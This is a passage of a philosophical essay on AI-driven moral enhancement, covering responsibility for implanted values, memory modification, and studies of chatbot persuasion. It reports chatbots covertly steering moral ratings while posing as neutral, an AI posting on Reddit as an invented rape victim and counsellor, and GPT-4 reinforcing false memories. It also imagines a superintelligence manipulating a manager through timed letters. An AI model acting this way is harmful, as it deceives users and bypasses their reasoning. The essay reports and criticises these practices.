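If she wholeheartedly endorses her new values, they are her own by Frankfurt's test, and she deserves as much credit as the deputy would. Frankfurt accepted this, writing in 2002 that if a manipulator gave someone a whole new character, she would be responsible for what she did with it, because circumstances beyond our control shape all of us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such theories internalist, since on them responsibility depends only on a person's present psychology, and says that accepting such a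 result means biting "a fairly large bullet".

Mele's view is externalist, meaning that the history of a person's motives also matters. Sally's old character ruled out killing anyone, and she was largely responsible for having that character. The manipulators removed it without giving her any chance to defend it, so Mele doesn't blame her for the murder. Similarly, Chuck had made himself into someone who would never help a stranger, and he did nothing to stop being that person.

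Frankfurt is right that nobody chooses her first values, but Mele seems to have the better answer, at least on Thursday morning. A girl whose parents teach her to be honest can compare the lesson with other things she cares about, and many children reject what their parents teach. The manager could not do this, because the superintelligence also replaced the values she would have used to judge the new ones.

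He may still go too far in giving her no credit. *Quality of will and radical value reversals* describes Billy, a good father whom manipulators make selfish overnight. Billy wakes before his three small children and considers leaving them alone all day while he plays golf. On the paper's approach, we judge people by the quality of their will, roughly how much they care about what matters morally. The overnight reversal can then reduce Billy's blame, but the paper says we should explain away the intuition that it removes it entirely. Credit might work the same way. The manager gave up her career because she cared about the pensioners, and they have good reason to thank her. But if the firm gave a prize for integrity, it should probably go to the deputy.

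On Frankfurt's view, a superintelligence could make everyone in a town admirable within days, while Mele's view implies that it could only make them behave admirably. Neither view settles whether it should. The argument from victims doesn't require anyone to deserve praise, and someone who sides with Frankfurt can still say that the dean wronged Beth by changing her against her wishes, regardless of who deserves the credit for her next book.

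The two views differ more over mistakes. If the superintelligence made the manager so devoted to openness that she told the whole office about a colleague's illness, Frankfurt would hold her responsible, while Mele would presumably put most of the blame on the superintelligence and its builders. On his view, a machine that rewrote a million people would be responsible for much of what they did next.

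### When the conduct becomes one's own

Mele's Sally is cruel for only a day, because the manipulators restore her the next night. A superintelligence would presumably leave Chuck kind for the rest of his life. If he spends his sixties nursing a sick wife, it would be strange to tell him that he deserves no credit because of something that happened when he was thirty.

In a 2025 paper, Mele connects a question about "instant agents", imaginary beings who come into existence as complete adults, with the question of how an ordinary child first becomes responsible for anything. A small child acts on values she got from her genes and her parents. If an unchosen starting point ruled out responsibility for ever, no adult would be responsible for anything, so Chuck's starting point shouldn't rule out his responsibility for ever.

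A plausible answer is that Chuck's conduct becomes his own gradually, as he tests his new values against experience and keeps or revises them. He lends money to a friend who cheats him, and has to decide whether to keep trusting people. He learns that kindness to his son sometimes means saying no to him. After enough such decisions, his character depends more on what he has learned than on what the machine installed, though there need not be an exact moment when this becomes true.

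It does require that he could have rejected the new values. Mele calls some values "unsheddable", meaning the person cannot get rid of them, at least for the time being. If Chuck's kindness is permanently unsheddable, forty years of living with it don't test it. If he can shed it, he may go back to killing people. The superintelligence would have to choose between protecting his future victims and letting him have a goodness he could claim as his own.

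A superintelligence might compromise by making only a man's aversion to murder permanent and leaving his other values open to revision. He would then deserve no credit for not killing his neighbours, but he might come to deserve some for being generous to them. The superintelligence would also have to tell him what it had done, since he could hardly reconsider a change he mistook for his own growth.

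A superintelligence that can predict Chuck's responses raises a further difficulty. Parents don't know which of their lessons a child will keep, but the superintelligence could simulate thousands of possible characters and install one it knew Chuck would endorse at seventy. If it had predicted a different response, it would have chosen a different character, much as Yudkowsky's machine adjusts its payment to bring your earnings to exactly a million dollars. Chuck would really reflect on his character, but the superintelligence would have chosen the conclusion he reached.

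### An artificial memory of the victim's pain

After his transformation, Chuck would still remember the murders and enjoying them. The memories might now horrify him. Alternatively, a superintelligence could start with his memories and rely on the horror to change his values.

In June 2024, Hashem Al-Ghaili, a filmmaker and molecular biologist, proposed something like this in a short computer-animated film on Instagram about Cognify, a "prison of the future". *Inside Cognify, the ‘prison of the future’ where AI rewires your brain* (Waite, 2024) describes offenders lying in pods, wearing headsets that give them artificial memories of crimes from the victims' side. According to Verdict, a business and technology publication, AI would tailor the memories to the crime and the offender's brain, and offenders could choose between the implant and an ordinary sentence.

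Cognify exists only as a concept and an animation, and no existing device can write a chosen memory into a human brain. LADbible reports that Al-Ghaili told *Wired* it could be ready in less than a decade if people overcame the ethical restrictions on testing it, but the obstacles are scientific too. Verdict cites a US figure that 71 per cent of released prisoners are arrested again within five years. This is a good reason to look for something better than prison, but it isn't evidence that artificial memories would work.

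Suppose a superintelligence gave a robber his victim's memory overnight, so that he woke up remembering how he lay on a pavement while a man kicked him. This might leave him frightened of robbers, or simply traumatised. Remorse is pain at having wronged somebody, and in this memory he hasn't wronged anybody. To feel remorse, he must also remember that he did the kicking, and care about what that was like for the other man.

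If he makes that connection, his remorse seems real. He committed the robbery, and he is sorry because of what it did to the victim. The memory is false, but a film about a robbery could have the same effect, and nobody would call his remorse fake because the actor wasn't hurt. However, he would know the film was fiction. If he takes the artificial memory for part of his own life, his remorse rests on a mistake and may not last once he learns where the memory came from. He could easily decide that the prison tricked him into feeling sorry.

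It would be worse for a man whom a jury had wrongly convicted. If the system gave him a memory of committing the crime, he would feel guilty for something he never did. The guilt would feel exactly like remorse to him, and he would probably stop appealing his conviction.

*AI in prison and restorative justice* (Faccini, 2026) asks whether Cognify is compatible with restorative justice, in which the people affected by a crime, often including the victim and the offender, discuss how to repair the harm. In one common form, they meet face to face with a trained facilitator. The victim can describe effects the offender hadn't imagined, such as no longer letting her children walk to school. She can ask why he chose her house. He can answer, apologise and agree to pay for the damage, and she can refuse the apology. With Cognify, there is nobody for the offender to apologise to, and his remorse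 does nothing for the person he hurt.

In 2013 Heather Strang, Lawrence Sherman and colleagues reviewed ten randomised trials of such meetings and found that the meetings modestly reduced repeat offending. Everyone in those trials had agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to someone like Chuck.

Many victims don't want to meet the person who hurt them, and murder victims can't. In such cases, a weaker version of Al-Ghaili's idea looks reasonable. The prison could show an offender a reconstruction based on the victim's account, with her permission, and tell him it is one. He could question it and discuss it afterwards. This would be indirect intervention, because it would work only if he thought about what he had seen.

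### What researchers can do to memories now

Existing methods can sometimes weaken the feeling attached to a memory. According to one theory, recalling a memory makes it briefly unstable, and the brain has to store it again, a process called reconsolidation. A drug that interferes with this process might weaken the memory permanently.

*Beyond extinction* (Kindt, Soeter and Vervliet, 2009) tested this on three groups of 20 volunteers, using propranolol, the heart drug that lowered scores on the racial bias test. On the first day, everyone learned to fear a picture of a spider because an electric shock sometimes followed it. On the second day, one group took propranolol before seeing the picture again, another took a placebo before seeing it, and the third took propranolol but didn't see it. On the third day, the researchers measured how strongly the volunteers blinked at a loud noise while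 looking at the picture, because frightened people startle more.

The group that had taken propranolol and seen the picture no longer had a heightened startle response to it, but the other two groups still did. A further shock brought the fear back in people on the placebo, but not in those whose fear the drug had removed. The people who had lost their fear still knew that the picture went with the shock.

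This was a two-day-old fear of a picture, which is very different from the memory of an assault. In *Reduction of PTSD Symptoms With Pre-Reactivation Propranolol Therapy*, Brunet and colleagues (2018) treated 60 adults with long-standing post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Once a week for six weeks, the patients took propranolol or a placebo 90 minutes before briefly recalling the trauma. Afterward, the propranolol group scored 11.5 points better than the placebo group on a standard clinical interview. The propranolol group improved by 1.76 standard deviations and the placebo group by 1.25, so most of the benefit on this measure came without propranolol, perhaps because recalling a trauma in a safe setting is itself a treatment. The difference was much larger on the patients' own ratings, which improved by 2.74 standard deviations with propranolol and 0.55 with the placebo. Only 15 patients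 in each group completed the full course, according to NEJM Journal Watch.

Later results have been less encouraging. Roullet, Vaiva and colleagues (2021), in *Traumatic memory reactivation with or without propranolol for PTSD*, also gave patients six weekly sessions. Both groups improved, and a week after treatment propranolol had done no better than the placebo. Three months after treatment, patients with severe initial symptoms were still improving if they had taken propranolol and getting worse if they hadn't. This may be a real effect or chance in a small subgroup. In Kindt's own laboratory, Stemerding, Stibbe and colleagues (2022), in *Demarcating the boundary conditions of memory reconsolidation*, failed to reproduce an earlier result about the kind of reminder that makes a fear memory unstable, though they warn that their data are hard to interpret.

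*Systematic review and meta-analysis of propranolol in the prevention and treatment* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) pooled seven trials with 251 people and calculated a relative risk of 0.65, which favours propranolol. But four of those trials gave the drug soon after a traumatic event to prevent PTSD, and another compared it with an antidepressant. Only Brunet's trial and Roullet's compared recall on propranolol with recall on a placebo, and their results conflict.

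Adding a false detail to a memory is easier. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), 200 people watched a silent video of an armed robbery. A quarter answered no questions before the memory test. The rest answered 25 questions, five of them misleading, on a form, with a chatbot that followed a fixed script, or with a chatbot running on the language model GPT-4. One misleading question mentioned a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot. When people accepted the false detail, the GPT-4 chatbot praised them and elaborated on it. Everyone took a memory test straight afterwards and again a week later.

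| How people answered the questions | False details accepted the same day | False details accepted a week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot with a fixed script | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the first day, people questioned by the GPT-4 chatbot had three times as many false memories as people who had answered no misleading questions. A week later they had less than twice as many, because the comparison group had begun to make more mistakes on its own. By then the chatbot had added an average of about 0.8 false details per person, out of a possible five. Chan and colleagues counted any answer on the "yes" side of a seven-point scale as a false memory, so some people may have answered yes because they trusted the police chatbot, without remembering a car.

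The same group later tested pictures in *Synthetic Human Memories* (Pataranutaporn and Archiwaranguprok, 2024), in which people looked at photographs and later saw either the same photographs or AI-altered versions. The MIT Media Lab, where much of the work took place, reports that AI-generated videos made from edited photographs roughly doubled false recollections but raised confidence in them by only a fifth. In another experiment, with 180 people, discussing an article with a misleading chatbot produced more false memories than reading a misleading summary. Chatbots can also improve memory. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) found that people who first gave a brief account to a chatbot did better in a later interview.

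It is much harder to implant a memory of a whole false event than of a car or a tattoo. In an experiment published in 1995 and described in Scientific American's *People Likely Aren’t as Susceptible to False Memories as Researchers Thought*, Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell misled people into thinking that a relative remembered them getting lost in a shopping mall as small children. About a quarter seemed to remember it. A larger repetition in 2023 put the figure at 35 per cent, as judged by researchers who read the participants' accounts. *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, a 2025 review, notes that only 14 per cent of the participants themselves reported a memory, while 52 per cent said they believed it had happened. Neuroscience News' *False Memories Are Harder to Create Than Once Thought* reports a reanalysis which found that nobody had formed a fully false memory and that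 some participants had described real occasions when they got lost.

For Cognify to work, the offender would have to remember a detailed event, not merely believe it happened. The memory would also have to last for years and make him treat people better. None of these experiments tested whether a false memory changes behavior.

### When it is wrong to change a memory

Even if technology could do all this, we would still have to decide when to use it. *The normativity of memory modification* (Liao and Sandberg, 2008) examines several reasons why changing a memory might be wrong. A useful test of these reasons is the manager's memory of her smaller theft ten years ago, which taught her that nobody checks. Deleting that memory might make her more nervous about the fraud, as if it were her first crime.

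The most obvious objection is that the manager would believe something false about her past. If someone asked whether she had ever stolen anything, she would say no and mean it. She might have forgotten the theft by herself in another twenty years, but this memory would be removed because losing it makes her easier to manage. She would also lose knowledge of herself, since the theft is her best evidence that she can't be trusted alone with other people's money.

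That loss also affects her identity. Leuenberger (2022), in *Memory Modification and Authenticity*, discusses the view that people understand who they are through a story about their lives, made from their memories. Forgetting one theft needn't ruin the story, but it could leave odd gaps. If she left her previous firm because she was afraid of getting caught, she would now have to invent another reason for leaving.

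Liao and Sandberg also ask whether a change would prevent an appropriate moral reaction. In *Should We Be Erasing Memories?*, Liao, Sandberg and Savulescu distinguish erasing a memory from reducing its emotional strength, as propranolol is supposed to do. For a woman who still panics fifteen years after a rape, dulling the memory removes pain she never deserved. If the rapist took the same drug to stop feeling guilty, he would still remember every fact but lose guilt he ought to feel.

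Sometimes people also have a duty to remember. A witness to a murder should keep the memory at least until the trial. The manager still owes money to the people she stole from, and if she forgets the debt, they will probably never be repaid, so the change harms them too.

Liao and Sandberg conclude that individuals should decide for themselves where there is no such duty and the change would not harm other people or the user in certain ways. Their conclusion leaves the rape victim free to take the drug, but it doesn't permit the superintelligence to edit the manager, because she hasn't decided anything and the people she stole from have a claim on what she remembers.

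### Improved or replaced

In *The Essential Moral Self* (2014), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols report five experiments on what ordinary people think makes someone the same person. Participants considered imaginary changes, such as a pill that permanently alters one part of the mind. They thought that losing or changing moral traits altered someone's identity more than any other mental change. Memories came next, especially personal ones, while eyesight and other basic abilities mattered little. A year later, Strohminger and Nichols surveyed 248 relatives of people with degenerative brain diseases. Those who saw a change in the patient's moral character were the most likely to feel that the patient had become someone else.

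If that is right, rewriting Chuck's morals overnight would change what made him Chuck. But most of these judgements concern people who lose something. In a 2015 paper, the philosopher Kevin Tobia described a man whose character changed after a brain injury. People were more likely to say that he was no longer the same man if he had become cruel than if he had become kind by a similar amount. So Chuck's neighbours might think that the kind Chuck had finally become his real self, though their judgement would probably reflect their hopes more than the facts about him.

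"He isn't the same person" can also mean either that a man has changed greatly or that he is literally someone else. A woman who says this of her husband after his brain disease usually means that he has changed in the ways she cares about most, not that she is a widow or that his bank account now belongs to a stranger. The surveys are good evidence about that sort of change, but rather weak evidence about whether a rewrite literally ends one person and starts another.

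A defender of the rewrite needs a consistent answer to whether the rewritten person is still the same person. Suppose Chuck, a murderer, is made kind overnight and asks to leave prison because the murderer no longer exists. If that is true, the superintelligence has destroyed Chuck and given his body to somebody nicer, rather than improving him, and its defenders have to justify this as they would justify killing him. If he is still Chuck, he has benefited, but he still owes something to the families of the people he killed.

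Keeping his memories would make the second description more convincing. A Chuck with new values and old memories could tell the police where the bodies are, tell the families what happened, and be ashamed of it. If the machine deleted his memories too, very little would connect the man who woke up with the one who went to bed.

The speed matters too. Some people change about as much between twenty and sixty as Chuck would overnight, and nobody says that they died. At each stage they keep most of what they cared about a year earlier, and use it to decide what to change. An overnight rewrite has no such stages. If the superintelligence spread the work over twenty years, it would be more plausible that Chuck survives, but he would still have no say in the changes, and he could kill someone before they were finished.

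In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who wants to be held to his values even if he later loses them. He will inherit large estates and wants to give the land to the peasants. He knows that he may grow selfish, so he signs a document that gives the land away and that only his wife can cancel. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age he asks her to cancel the document.

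The manager could have said the same in January, when she authorised the superintelligence to stop her. If she is someone else by Thursday, the person holding the pen can't release the machine from its promise to the January manager, just as the older Russian can't speak for the younger one. But the same reasoning undermines the promise, because the January manager had no more right to authorise a change to this woman's mind than to a stranger's.

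## Chatbots that change moral judgements

A chatbot can already shift some moral judgements in five minutes of conversation. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants read about eight mildly bad acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep in class. They rated how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and how much punishment it deserved, then talked with a chatbot for five minutes and rated the act again.

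For four of the acts, the chatbot discussed what she had just read and secretly tried to move her rating. It argued for leniency if she had given more than 5, for strictness if she had given less than 5, and in a random direction if she had given exactly 5. The researchers had instructed it to present itself as a neutral ethics coach and never to reveal which way it was pushing. For the other four acts, the control, a second chatbot talked about harmless topics, such as whether she preferred cats or dogs. About two weeks later, 47 of the participants rated all eight acts again.

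| Average immorality rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral conversation (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

Teng and colleagues report very large effects of 1.58 standard deviations for strictness straight after the conversation, 2.27 for strictness two weeks later, and 0.83 to 1.05 for leniency. These figures look too high. Dividing each change by the ordinary spread of the ratings gives about 0.95 for strictness at both times, and 0.6 to 0.7 for leniency. The researchers also say the effect grew over the two weeks, but their tests found no significant difference between the second and third ratings.

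Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle on their own. High ratings that the chatbot had not tried to change held steady during the session but fell over the next two weeks, so some of the lasting leniency may be ordinary drift. The immediate effect is more certain, because ratings in the control condition did not change in those five minutes.

It is less clear that anybody's *values* changed. The researchers had chosen acts that people in a pilot survey rated as moderately immoral, and those people were not very sure of their ratings. The average rating also never crossed the middle of the scale. For example, someone who thought promoting a relative was fairly harmless came to think it somewhat less harmless.

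Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and equally convincing, and Teng and colleagues conclude from this that participants didn't notice the steering. This is weak evidence, because a participant might realise that one chatbot kept making excuses for the manager and still like it as much as the one that asked about cats. The researchers do not report asking anyone whether the chatbot had seemed to take a side.

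The experiment also did not measure conduct, since no participant had to decide whether to promote a relative or report a colleague who had. Even the ratings of punishment, which seem a little closer to action, barely followed the ratings of immorality. Overall, punishment ratings shifted slightly straight after the conversation, and the shift had disappeared two weeks later, though people whom the chatbot had pushed towards strictness did by then want heavier punishments. The experiment gives no reason to think that such a conversation would stop anyone from stealing from a pension fund.

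The neutral conversations didn't discuss the acts, so we can't tell whether a friend making the same points would have done as well as the chatbot. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people, though on British policy questions. AI moved opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale than elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. This advantage disappeared when the researchers restricted AI to messages as short and slow as the debaters' and gave the debaters extra coaching. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money to charity, so it can influence what people do as well as what they think.

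### The experiment on r/changemyview

Unlike the participants in Hong Kong, the Reddit users in a University of Zurich experiment did not know that they were taking part in research or talking to a machine. Over about four months in 2024 and 2025, the researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments on the forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it. A poster who changes her mind awards the successful commenter a "delta". The researchers posted the comments from accounts that looked like ordinary people's. On different accounts, the AI claimed to be a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second AI model first guessed the poster's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from her earlier posts, to help tailor the argument to her.

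The users knew nothing about this. The forum forbids undisclosed AI comments, and the researchers told its moderators only in March 2025, after the experiment had ended. The moderators told the users on 26 April. The researchers said that disclosure would have made the experiment impossible, and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was harmless.

In 2024 a university ethics commission advised the researchers to tell participants as much as possible and to obey the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The moderators later complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that it had formally warned the lead researcher, but that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk, so suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Reddit then threatened legal action. The researchers decided not to publish,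 and the university promised stricter reviews.

In a draft summary, the researchers claimed that AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. Nobody has properly reviewed that figure, and it doesn't measure how well AI argues, because an account that can invent a painful past has an advantage over a person limited to her real one.

These users had asked for someone to change their minds, which is the best defence of the experiment, but inviting strangers on a forum to argue means agreeing to hear from people who follow its rules, and it does not cover made-up evidence. If a man tells a woman there that he was raped and disagrees with her about how courts should treat victims, she gives his opinion extra weight because he has been through it. In this case the man was invented, so she may have reasoned well from evidence that someone had made up.

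### When argument becomes direct intervention

Both experiments used only words, and some of the arguments were probably good, but words can also bypass a person's reasoning. In *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, the philosopher Francisco Lara says this can be done by exploiting the non-rational parts of her psychology or by influencing her in a way she cannot see. He thinks AI assistants could be especially good at both, since they could learn from her past behaviour and keep rearranging her options so that the intended one always looked best.

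The imaginary rape victim is easy to judge because he supplied false evidence, like the chatbot that led witnesses to remember a robber's car that had never existed. The Hong Kong chatbot is harder to judge because it raised considerations that do bear on how bad an act is, such as whether the harm was foreseeable and what pressure the person was under. A friend might say the same things. But the chatbot stressed one side while posing as neutral, and it would have stressed the other side if the participant's first rating had been different. It may have brought some people closer to the truth, if the right rating was somewhere in the middle, but the researchers' rule for choosing a direction didn't take into account which rating was right.

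A superintelligence could do much more without lying. Suppose it wants to talk the manager out of stealing her firm's pension fund. It tries ten thousand approaches on a detailed model of her mind and finds that she will give up the plan if she reads one particular pensioner's letter at eleven at night, just after an upsetting phone call from her mother. The letter is genuine and everything in it is true, and the superintelligence makes sure it arrives at eleven.

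One test is whether her change of mind depends on the quality of the reasons. A good argument against theft relies on facts about theft, so it should fail, or at least fail more often, against an honest transfer. If the superintelligence could as easily have found a letter that made her abandon an honest transfer, her judgement isn't separating good reasons from bad ones. In that case, the machine has chosen her conclusion and used her reasoning to bring her to it. This amounts to direct intervention and needs the same justification as changing her brain.

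A good barrister can also argue either side of a case, and people don't usually say that barristers bypass the jury's reasoning. But courts give the other side its own barrister, let the jury take its time, and make sure everyone knows whom each barrister represents. A superintelligence could offer similar protection by telling the manager what it was trying to get her to do, giving her the best reply to its own argument, and leaving her alone until the morning. Slowing down may help too, since Hackenburg and colleagues' AI sent 294 words at a time, more than five times as many as the debaters, and lost its advantage when it could not send so many.

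These safeguards would sometimes fail to stop the manager. A defender of the argument from victims could then say that a cunningly timed letter is a minor wrong compared with the loss of six hundred pensions, and this seems right if nothing gentler will work. But this defence justifies the letter by its benefit to the pensioners, so the superintelligence can't also claim that it respected the manager's autonomy because it only talked to her.

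### An adviser or a questioner

Philosophers have proposed machines that would help people with moral decisions openly and at their own request. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) starts with a woman holding an empty cup. She cares about the environment but doesn't know what the cup is made of, or whether anyone will recycle what goes into a particular bin. The proposed adviser would ask for her values, collect the facts, and tell her which option fits those values best. It would resemble the philosopher Roderick Firth's ideal observer, an unbiased judge who knows every fact, except that it would apply her principles instead of deciding which principles are correct.

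An adviser like this would serve a selfish user as faithfully as a kind one, so Giubilini and Savulescu add some basic "moral filters". For instance, it would not advise anyone to kill or steal. They accept that killing or stealing is occasionally right, and that people would have to manage those cases without its help. If the manager wanted above all to save two hundred factory jobs, the adviser would not plan the fraud, but it might find her a lawful loan.

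They also think surprising advice would make people reflect. Suppose a user says she is a utilitarian, someone who thinks people should do whatever produces the most wellbeing overall, and the adviser tells her to give half her income to charity. She might decide to give a third of it instead, or decide that she isn't a utilitarian.

Lara thinks most users would do much less than this. Once the woman has entered her values, she can accept each verdict without understanding how it follows from them. If she stopped using the machine, she would choose as badly as before. His alternative, which he calls SocrAI, would have the user propose an answer and then question her about it, rather than give a verdict. It would ask whether her facts are right, her ideas are clear and her conclusion follows, and how the other people involved would see the matter. It would have no moral position of its own,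 so the decision would remain hers. Over time, she should get better at deciding without it.

Lara admits that this would often be unpleasant and would appeal only to people who already want to examine their lives. Embezzlers probably don't want to, so neither design would do much for their victims, though both might help people who do wrong through carelessness or confusion.

Asking questions also doesn't make a chatbot neutral. Much like SocrAI, the Hong Kong chatbot restated the participant's reasons, offered comparisons and ended each turn with a question, while pushing her towards a rating set by the researchers' rule. Users couldn't easily tell from the conversation whether a chatbot was covertly persuading them, so someone independent would have to inspect its instructions.

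*AI Moral Enhancement* (Volkman and Gabriels, 2023) suggests having several AI mentors, each openly representing a different tradition, such as Stoicism, Buddhism or Aristotle's ethics. This seems better than a single machine that claims to be neutral, because the user knows each mentor's point of view and can hear them disagree. Value lock-in would also be less likely than if everybody consulted the same adviser.

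### Relying on a machine's verdicts

Volkman and Gabriels' main worry about machines that give moral verdicts is that people will lose the skill of moral judgement if they don't practise it. A person who always does what the machine recommends may stop asking whether it is right, much as a chief executive might avoid a moral question by calling a decision purely economic. The machine's mistakes would then become harder to correct, because people whose own judgement had weakened would have nothing to check them against. Volkman and Gabriels mention Rosa Parks. An adviser that followed the law in Alabama in 1955 would have told her to give up her bus seat to a white passenger.

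They base this on reasoning about how skills work and do not test it in an experiment. People rely on experts all the time without obvious harm. A patient who takes her doctor's advice about antibiotics doesn't become worse at thinking about her health, and someone who lets an adviser find the right bin loses very little. But a patient can usually see whether she gets better, while there is no such simple test of moral advice, so a user who no longer thinks about moral questions is unlikely to notice when the advice is wrong.

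In *Limitations of Computational Morality*, Richter (2026) doubts that today's systems have moral expertise. There are no agreed answers to test them against, and knowing the right answer wouldn't be enough, because an expert must also understand the reasons for it and recognise when a principle no longer fits the case. Richter's example is a proposal to save money by refusing expensive treatment to old people. A utilitarian calculation might support it, but a competent judge would also consider the objection that everyone deserves equal respect at any age. Recent versions of ChatGPT tend to give utilitarian answers to moral dilemmas, and a user who doesn't know this may assume that the utilitarian answer is simply the correct one.

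Richter also argues that people need resistance to develop good judgement. Good friends and teachers sometimes tell us we are wrong. A chatbot that mostly agrees with its user, or an adviser that works only from the preferences she has given it, may make her more confident without improving her judgement.

A superintelligence might well have the understanding that Richter finds missing in existing systems. Its users would still face the problem of resistance, perhaps in a worse form, because they would have less reason to argue with its advice as the advice improved.

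### A moral machine that loses its own users

An assistant could also limit what it does for its user without changing her judgement. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study what would happen if some people chose an AI agent that could never cheat on their behalf.

Suppose that people trade through AI agents, and that each trader can be honest or cheat. Using the numbers with which Ao and Wu illustrate their model, a trader earns:

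| | The other trader is honest | The other trader cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She is honest | 3 | 0 |
| She cheats | 5 | 1 |

Selfish traders care only about these earnings, so they always cheat. The others are *conditional cooperators*, who get an extra 3 units of satisfaction when both sides are honest. For them, mutual honesty is worth 6, more than the 5 they would get by cheating an honest partner. But if their partner cheats, they would rather cheat too and earn 1 than be honest and earn nothing. So honesty makes sense for them only if they think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other trader will be honest.

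Suppose 40 per cent of traders are conditional cooperators, and nobody can tell who they are. That is less than half, so they all cheat to protect themselves, and everyone earns 1.

The model then adds a "moral AI" that can only be honest, and each trader can see which AI the other is using. A cooperator who adopts the moral AI no longer has to prove that she is trustworthy. Everyone can see that she cannot cheat, so other cooperators are honest with her. Of the cooperators, 70 per cent adopt it, which is 28 per cent of all traders. The rest keep an unrestricted AI, deal honestly with anyone who uses the moral one, and cheat everybody else.

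The split settles at 70 per cent because a cooperator then averages 2.4 with either AI. A cooperator with the moral AI gets 6 from the 40 per cent of traders who are cooperators and nothing from the selfish. A cooperator with the unrestricted AI gets 6 from the 28 per cent of traders who use the moral AI and 1 from the other 72 per cent.

So far the moral AI has made everyone better off. But selfish traders gain the most, because they can cheat people whose AI won't let them cheat back. A selfish trader now earns 5 from 28 per cent of the population and 1 from the rest, an average of 2.12. Cooperators earn an average of only 1.31, not counting their extra satisfaction.

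Ao and Wu then assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time, as it might if people imitated the successful. The selfish share grows, so a user of the moral AI meets more cheats, and fewer cooperators think it worth using:

| Cooperators as a share of all traders | Traders using the moral AI | Average earnings of a cooperator | Average earnings of a selfish trader |
|---|---|---|---|
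| 40% | 28% | 1.31 | 2.12 |
| 30% | 16% | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 20% | 4% | 0.98 | 1.16 |
| 17% (one in six) | 0% | 1 | 1 |

The share of cooperators stops falling at one in six traders. By then nobody uses the moral AI, everyone cheats, and everyone earns 1, as they did at the start. Without the moral AI, both types would have kept earning the same, and two in five traders would still be cooperators.

No individual trader changes her values in this model, which also depends on some strong assumptions. Traders meet at random, deal with each other only once, and can't build up a reputation. Choosing an AI costs nothing. The moral AI has to be honest even with an obvious cheat, whereas a sensible person would trade with someone else. Ao and Wu have no data on whether real preferences spread in this way, so their result is a warning about what could happen.

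Relaxing some of the assumptions changes the results. If traders can recognise the other side's AI only half the time, the moral AI protects its users less, and they abandon it sooner. Cooperators then level off at a third of the population instead of a sixth. If the AI occasionally malfunctions and lets its user cheat, it becomes slightly more attractive, so people use it for longer and the cooperators' share falls a little further.

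The most important change is to let people refuse a deal. Suppose both traders earn 2 if either walks away. Everyone might then use the moral AI and refuse to deal with anyone who doesn't. Selfish traders would use it too, because otherwise they would earn 2 instead of 3. All traders would be honest and earn the same, and the cooperators would stop dwindling. But this depends on what people expect of one another. The model also allows outcomes in which selfish traders still earn more than cooperators, but none in which cooperators earn more.

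A superintelligence could get the good outcome more reliably by requiring everyone to use the restricted AI. Nobody could then exploit anybody, and every trader would earn 3. Like Yudkowsky's better rules, this would protect people without altering anyone's mind.

### The rules on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or others. It covers techniques that have this effect as well as those designed to have it. A separate clause forbids exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic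 circumstances. Companies that break these rules face fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Because Article 5 requires significant harm, it may not cover manipulation that makes people behave better. If a superintelligence deceived the manager into abandoning her fraud, it would impair her ability to make an informed decision, but it might not significantly harm anybody.

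Anthropic goes further in the constitution it published in January 2026 to guide the training of its Claude models. The constitution says that Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It rules out techniques that exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass a person's rational agency, even for a good cause. If Claude would not be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing her, or would expect her to be upset when she found out, the constitution says something has probably gone wrong. The letter that arrived at eleven at night would presumably fail this test. Because Claude talks to so many people, Anthropic also wants it to be cautious about promoting its own views and to encourage people to think for themselves.

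OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, forbids the assistant to steer users in pursuit of its own agenda. OpenAI counts psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts and selectively emphasising one side as steering. The Hong Kong chatbot, which ran on a model made by the Chinese company ByteDance, did emphasise one side, but it was pursuing the researchers' agenda rather than its own. OpenAI covers such cases with a broader commitment not to let anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation. Ao and Wu point out that both companies fix some rules for everyone and let businesses and users adjust others.

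These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, but the models do not always comply. A model that follows the rules can still act wrongly if someone gives it false information. For example, the Zurich researchers told the AI that the Reddit users had given informed consent, so it need not worry about ethics or privacy.

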